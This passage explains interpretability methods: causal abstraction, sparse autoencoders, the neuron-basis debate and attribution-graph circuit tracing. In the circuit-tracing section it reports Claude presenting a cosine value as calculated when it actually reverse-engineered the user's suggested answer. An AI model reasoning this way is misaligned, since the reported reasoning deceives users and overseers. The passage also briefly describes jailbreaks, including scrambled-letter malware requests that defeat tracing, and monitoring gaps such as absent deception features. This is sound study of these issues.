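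1. Write down a candidate algorithm with at least one intermediate variable. Here the variable records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and the algorithm outputs the other name.
2. Propose an alignment map, which specifies what part of the network's activations corresponds to the variable and how to read its value.
3. Choose a second prompt in which the variable has a different value, such as "Omar and Lena found a coin. Omar gave it to".
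4. Run the algorithm on the Juana prompt, but set the variable to its value from the Omar prompt, "first". The algorithm now outputs "Kristi".
5. Run the network on the Juana prompt, and patch in the corresponding part of its activations from the Omar prompt.
6. Check whether the network also answers "Kristi". If it answers "Lena", the patch has probably carried over a name instead of the position of the repeated name.
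7. Repeat with many pairs of prompts. The share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A successful patch creates a small misrepresentation. The internal state now corresponds to a repeated first name, which is false of the Juana prompt, and the model gives the matching wrong answer. High accuracy over many pairs is therefore evidence for all three of Harding's conditions.

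Researchers rarely know in advance where in a model's activations to find a variable. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation space in which patching along certain axes makes the model give the hypothesized algorithm's answers. But the search optimizes only for this effect on the output, which more than one mechanism can produce.

### The patching illusion

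Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and then

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output depends on x only through h₃. Like b in the earlier example, h₁ carries x perfectly but does not affect the output. h₂ is always zero, though any other value would change the output.

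If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁, which the output ignores, and moves part of it into h₂, which normally never varies. The result makes it look as though we had found where the network stores x, even though h₃ still holds the old value.

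The same thing can happen in a real model. Previous work had traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes prompts like the one about Juana, and one MLP layer seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that layer which, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so that on average the model preferred the wrong name, and the reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part with no effect on later computation.

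Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that these are discoveries about how networks distribute information, not illusions. They argue that the test of removing the ignored part would classify even h₃ as illusory. Patching from 5 into 1 along h₃ gives 5, but patching along what remains of h₃ after the removal gives only 1.8. The output drops because this calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale the vector to length one, as the original definition of patching requires, the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so this test can't distinguish the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in the toy case, since rotating the hidden layer would swap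 the directions' roles.

The dispute over GPT-2 is more informative. Wu and colleagues note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Their own studies often report much higher rates, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a signal over several components, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

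When Makelov and colleagues replaced the whole MLP layer's activation, the preference for the right name slightly *strengthened*. This is the most telling result for the question of representation. Pushing the layer's activation along the right direction can change the answer, but there is little sign that the layer normally influences it. The layer may contain two signals that cancel exactly, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because their results suggest that a great many layers would have to contain such pairs.

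### Many explanations of one network

Even without an illusion, more than one explanation may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The first algorithm has an intermediate variable for "both inputs are 1", which the second doesn't need. So we can't say whether the network represents "both inputs are 1" without knowing which algorithm it implements.

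The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork. They also tested two candidate algorithms by causal abstraction and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, with at least one for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment with different layer sizes, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five.

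These are toy networks, and a large language model might have fewer valid explanations. Training one network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast range of tasks, so the same effect may occur in them, but nobody can count their explanations exhaustively. The researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that was larger than the toy ones and trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

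Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not mind having several explanations of it. But someone claiming that the model represents a particular property needs to know whether the explanations disagree about that property. If every surviving explanation includes a variable for the repeated name's position, the claim that the model represents that position is fairly safe. If only some do, researchers need an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

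### Why the map needs restrictions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs always produce different activations. In every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some activation. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

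The main idea of the proof is that if every activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and output a patched activation that leads to the required answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network, much as a powerful probe can learn labels that the model never computed.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect interchange accuracy with untrained language models, whose weights were still random, when the task was to complete prompts with the right name. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet their most complex map gave near-perfect alignment throughout training. With linear maps, alignment improved roughly as the model's performance did.

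The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which works if the model stores the variable along a direction. But a researcher who assumes this can't cite the result as evidence that the model stores it that way. Linear maps might also miss concepts that a model arranges in a circle. And they sometimes scored higher than the models' own accuracy on the task, so the restriction doesn't fully solve the problem.

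Testing the map on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, so it had not learned a general way to find the repeated name. Researchers can also run the same procedure on an untrained network as a control, and distrust any result that also appears there. They can also check whether a conclusion depends on the tool's complexity, as *Refit the Probe* did by comparing linear and non-linear probes. In models trained one way, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the non-linear probe 0.969. In models trained another way, they scored 0.560 and 0.525, so the non-linear probe found nothing that the linear probe had missed.

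None of these restrictions would rule out the rival explanations of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues found those explanations with very simple maps, which assigned variables to small groups of neurons. A simple map that works on new inputs is good evidence that the network contains the variable the map describes, but weaker evidence that the network computes its answer the way the algorithm does.

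## Are features the units in which a model represents concepts?

Probing and causal abstraction require researchers to guess in advance what a model represents. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders to discover this without guessing first. Many also hoped that the resulting features would be the model's own units, so that a list of active features would show which concepts the model was using. Several experiments have since provided evidence against this. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers could have studied the model's neurons all along.

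### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations while leaving that model unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, with one entry for each feature. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which allows most features to be off at any moment. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

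loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error measures how far the decoder's reconstruction is from the original activation. The other term penalizes activity in f, with a strength λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers also fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

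This example reuses the activation (3, 1) at "Dallas", with its entries labeled u and v. The autoencoder has three features for these two dimensions. Suppose training has produced the following formulas and directions, with b_dec at zero.

| Feature | Encoder, before ReLU | Value on (3, 1) | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.25v − 0.25 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Cattle | u − 0.75v − 0.25 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
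| Snow | −v − 0.25 | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2.6, 0.8), which misses the original by (0.4, 0.2), a squared error of 0.2. If λ is 0.8, the penalty on activity is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the loss is 2.6. Values of 1.25 for Texas and 2.25 for cattle would have rebuilt the activation exactly, but the penalty alone would have made the loss 2.8. Training therefore leaves some error. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f, so training no longer favours low values in this way.

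This procedure doesn't name the features, so the Texas feature starts out as an unlabeled column of numbers. To label it, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. Passages on which the feature is only weakly active are also worth including, since they often fit the label less well. To test the label, researchers can give it to a language model that hasn't seen the feature's activity and ask it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

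That score measures only what accompanies the feature's activity, so researchers use steering to test the feature's effects. In the example, they might hold the Texas feature at 4 instead of 1. This adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, which becomes (4.8, 3.4). They leave the reconstruction error in place so that nothing else changes. If the label is right, the model should produce more text about Texas.

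### From small models to Claude and GPT-4

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small language models, and Anthropic applied it to a single-layer transformer the same year. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

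The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. This suggests that the feature does more than detect the words "Golden Gate". When the researchers raised its activation far above its usual range, Claude said it was the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code. Claude predicted an error message for a correct program when the researchers raised that feature's activation.

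Templeton and colleagues also looked for neurons that matched their features. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. At the time, this seemed a good reason to prefer features to neurons.

A few weeks later, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an autoencoder for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They used the TopK method, gave it 16 million features and trained it on 40 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved predictably as they added features and computing power, which suggested that they could capture more of the model just by scaling further.

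Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of Claude or GPT-4, but they can download Google DeepMind's Gemma models. In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, the same month Nanda's team announced its pragmatic turn. It covers every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including versions trained for chat. It also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and are used in attribution graphs. Researchers can use these tools to check whether a finding holds across model sizes, or whether chat training changed a feature.

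### Features that depend on the dictionary

If features were the model's own units, a larger dictionary should add features that the smaller one missed and leave the rest unchanged. Templeton and colleagues' larger dictionaries did add some new concepts, but existing features also split. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Because the researcher chose the size of the dictionary, we can't use the number of San Francisco features to count the model's San Francisco concepts. This holds even if the features all represent real things at different scales, such as a city and its neighbourhoods.

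Absorption is harder to defend because it makes feature labels false. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed off for "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included the "starts with S" direction. They found this problem across hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve it.

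This happens because of the loss. Suppose Texas and cattle usually appear together in the training text. An autoencoder with one "Texas cattle" feature pointing along (3, 1) would rebuild the Dallas activation exactly, with a value of about 3.16. Its loss would be 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53, lower than the 2.6 for two separate features. The Texas feature would then stay off in texts about Texan cattle, even if the model still used the Texas direction there as usual.

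Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, for Gemma Scope 2. This method requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation by itself, then a larger part, and so on up to the whole. The first part needs general features that work everywhere, because it must rebuild the activation without specific features to cover the exceptions.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each dictionary had 131,000 features, and only about 30% were shared across runs. The features that didn't recur may still carry information about the text, but it is hard to regard them as *the* units in which Llama represents concepts.

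### Readable features in random networks

An autoencoder might produce readable features regardless of what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared Pythia models, a family of open language models, with copies that had random weights. They trained autoencoders on both and had a language model label the features and score the labels. In many settings, the trained models and the random copies had similar label scores and reconstruction measures. The random copies had learned nothing, so a high average score can't show that an autoencoder has found what a trained model learned.

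This can happen because text has structure before any model processes it, and even a random network gives the same token similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "nature" in a network that has no concept of nature. When Anthropic randomized the weights of its one-layer model in 2023, it found mostly features for single tokens, and the others were hard to interpret. Defenders can reply that the abstract features are the interesting ones and that averages hide them. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are and always running a random baseline. The Golden Gate Bridge feature should do well on such a test, since there is no reason for a random network to represent a photograph of the bridge and its Japanese name with the same feature.

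*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random ones scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. In a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, ordinary autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct data well even when most of the units it finds are wrong.

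### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder misses by replacing the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at a single layer usually makes a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI had estimated roughly a tenth for its GPT-4 autoencoder. To study how features at several layers interact, researchers would have to replace several activations at once, which might make the predictions even worse.

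Published scores make the damage look smaller because they often measure the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers compared with deleting the activation, which is a very weak baseline. Bushnaq points out that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because later improvements take much more computing power. Gao basically agreed, but also wanted researchers to judge autoencoders by how well a feature's activity can be explained. Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite the error.

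In March 2025, Nanda's team published a test of that guess, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data, such as jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts, but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

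The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, and that probe too generalized worse than the one trained on the original activations. So the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent, even though the concept was easy to read from the original activations. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

These results came from one concept, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found much the same across 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They made the task harder by using few examples, wrong labels or shifted data, which should have favoured a good dictionary. Probes on features sometimes did better, but they had no consistent advantage over the best simple methods.

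Marks's objection that such tests don't measure whether features are real has some merit. "Harmful intent" might be a category that people impose on many narrower things the model represents, in which case no single feature should match it. Even then, the probe on 20 features should have generalized better if it had found those narrower things. Peng, Movva and colleagues defend autoencoders on more practical grounds in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). When researchers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, they should train a probe. Autoencoders are for cases where they don't know what to look for, as in the auditing games in which teams search a model for a planted goal.

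### Are the neurons readable after all?

Autoencoder features might be artefacts of training, but neurons are certainly part of the model. Researchers had turned away from neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, which they took as evidence of superposition.

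Cammarata rejected both readings in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The neuron also responds to pointed fox faces and jets of flame, and round objects suppress it, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay. The supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera symmetrically. Researchers had misread these neurons partly because they used an algorithm that generates the image that most excites a neuron, and InceptionV1's training data contained so many dogs that the algorithm tended to produce dogs.

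Cammarata also added later architectural improvements to InceptionV1 and retrained it at the same size on the same data. In the improved network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then looked for superposition where it should be strongest. As 高 describes it, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable but broader, with one covering curves at angles that had previously taken ten neurons. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, these ten should have been hard to interpret. Autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

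For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

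Cammarata admits that these percentages depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A patient reader can connect almost any two concepts through a chain of associations, and so can find unity too easily. A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts its activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though this was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. The researchers also removed neurons and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions. In the range where a neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

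Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9%. For each token, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. With that many neurons, someone could understand each one and still not know how they jointly produced a word.

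*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports on other sceptics who doubted how much the essay changes. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

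Combinations of neurons seemed to matter in earlier work on InceptionV1. The network has neurons that detect curves at particular angles, with gaps between those angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that autoencoders could recover curve detectors for some of the missing angles, though these detectors weren't apparent in any single neuron.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have found more support for neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which are unrelated contexts. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning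 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A model with readable neurons could still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where they need to much more, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be largely right about neurons, while researchers who read the residual stream would still need probes, autoencoders or some other way to separate overlapping concepts.

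### What a labelled feature is evidence of

A model may also have no single correct set of units. Suppose it represents an elephant as the sum of directions for "large", "grey" and "has a trunk". A dictionary could rebuild the activation from those three features or from a single "elephant" feature. Later layers might use the "large" direction to compute whether the animal fits in a car, and the combined direction to retrieve the fact that elephants live in herds. Each set of features would then correctly describe part of the computation.

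If a single label predicts its feature's activation on new texts, a developer can still conclude that the activation carries information about the concept in texts of that kind. To show that the model uses that information, researchers have to intervene on the feature at naturally occurring strengths, as they would with a probe's direction.

Inferring anything from a feature that stays off is riskier. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in a dictionary of 34 million features. A "deception" feature may stay off while a model writes a misleading answer because the model doesn't represent the answer as deceptive, because another feature has absorbed the concept in that context, or because the autoencoder has left the concept in its reconstruction error.

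## Can researchers trace the steps between a question and an answer?

A list of active features doesn't show how a model reached its answer. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas, Texas and Austin may all be active, but the model might still have gone straight from Dallas to Austin without using the Texas features. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding which features influenced which others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

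### Building the graph

Tracing these steps with sparse autoencoders is difficult because an MLP lies between the features of one layer and those of the next. The MLP is non-linear, so one feature's effect on another depends on everything else that is active. Transcoders avoid this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, so their features can stand in for its neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

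Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If features could contribute only to their own layer, a concept that persists through ten layers might need ten features, which would clutter the graph. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

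Researchers build a "replacement model" by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Explaining a particular answer requires a closer match, so the researchers adjust the replacement to one prompt. At each layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each head copies from each position) and the factors that rescale the vectors between layers at their values from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the original output, but this is no evidence that it works the same way, because the researchers have added back everything it got wrong.

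With these quantities fixed, the total input to each feature is a simple sum. In the attribution graph, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The strength of the edge between two features is

edge strength = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature, and 0.3 from an error term. The total is 3.5, and the Texas feature supplies 57% of it.

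A short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role. For example, when the model was completing an acronym, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated all three as one unit.

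The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't regroup the features to fit the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features and then to "say Austin". The word "capital" activated a group of "say a capital" features, which also promoted "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but "say a capital" barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

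To find the California features for the swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento", the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The resulting graph had the same structure, with California and Sacramento replacing Texas and Austin. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

The Dallas graph also had connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so Claude seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a memorized association. The swap shows that changing the Texas step can change the answer, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Anthropic later also looked for unspoken steps like this one in the J-space, a set of activations tied to words the model could say.

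### A planned rhyme

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. Because Claude writes one token at a time, the researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme.

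When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both words and activated "green", it could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. Steering at other positions had no such effect. The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", which suggests the features carry some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

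This is good evidence that an internal state can represent a word several tokens before the model writes it and influence the words leading up to it. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some plans. Anthropic later studied the original couplet with natural language autoencoders.

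### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together, the two results gave 95. The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table.

The model needs this intermediate step, with features for narrower combinations of digits, before it can represent the sum. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5, and its input was the sum of one contribution from each digit. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would then have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because both totals use the same four contributions. If the feature is active on both correct pairs, that total is positive, so the feature must also be active on at least one wrong pair.

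Suppressing "ends in 6" changed Claude's answer to 98, as though both numbers ended in 9, while the path that estimates the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. By the same pattern, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The experiments support the claim that there are two separate paths, but the researchers can't predict exactly what happens when one is disturbed.

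The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic, for example when Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it more plausible that the feature represents a step in addition, since it has the same function in a very different text.

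The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where Claude said it had carried the 1, and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, and that training separately shaped how it adds. Claude's explanation of its method is wrong, but this doesn't mean that Claude knew the real method and concealed it.

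The mismatch was more worrying on a harder problem. A user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When the problem instead involved a square root that it could calculate, Claude got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

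### How much the graphs miss

These are successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words, whereas a model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words.

Researchers have no single measure of how much of a model's computation they have captured. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. In one representative graph, before pruning, researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features. The rest originated in error terms, which they can't interpret or trace to a cause. The gaps can be worst where a developer most wants an explanation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled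 letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the graphs predicted the effects of interventions. A graph's estimate of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features together and reported the layers where the effect was largest. These tests support the broad outline of a graph better than its individual edges.

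### Adding the missing attention

Because the researchers fixed the attention patterns, the original graphs could show what an attention head copied but not why it attended to that position. For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the graph showed only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in July 2025. If a head's query and key are both sums of features, their attention score, which measures how well they match, is a sum with one term for each pair of features:

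attention score = sum over pairs of (query feature × key feature × weight for that pair)

In the example, earlier heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, Claude predicted common names for aunts.

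Researchers also used the method to explain Claude's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Some attention heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, which was active on 1945, and copied the letter B from that option. The researchers could change Claude's choice by suppressing the feature on 1945 and activating it on another option.

The new graphs use sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why an attention head gave the other positions little weight, which may matter as much as why it attended to one.

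### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a layer that turns a list of numbers into their absolute values. It needs only two ReLUs for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognized this input and produced the whole answer at once, although the original layer doesn't treat this input specially. Memorizing the input helped the transcoder because training penalizes active features, and it now needed one instead of three.

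This could mislead researchers. Suppose only the memorizing feature is active near the repeated input, and it writes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 to each of the first three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), the transcoder correctly returns (1, 1, 1). If a researcher lowers the first number to 0.5, the original layer returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph based on the transcoder would wrongly show every output depending on all three inputs.

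Olah largely fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. This removed the memorizing feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as preliminary and presents the fix only as a promising direction for real models.

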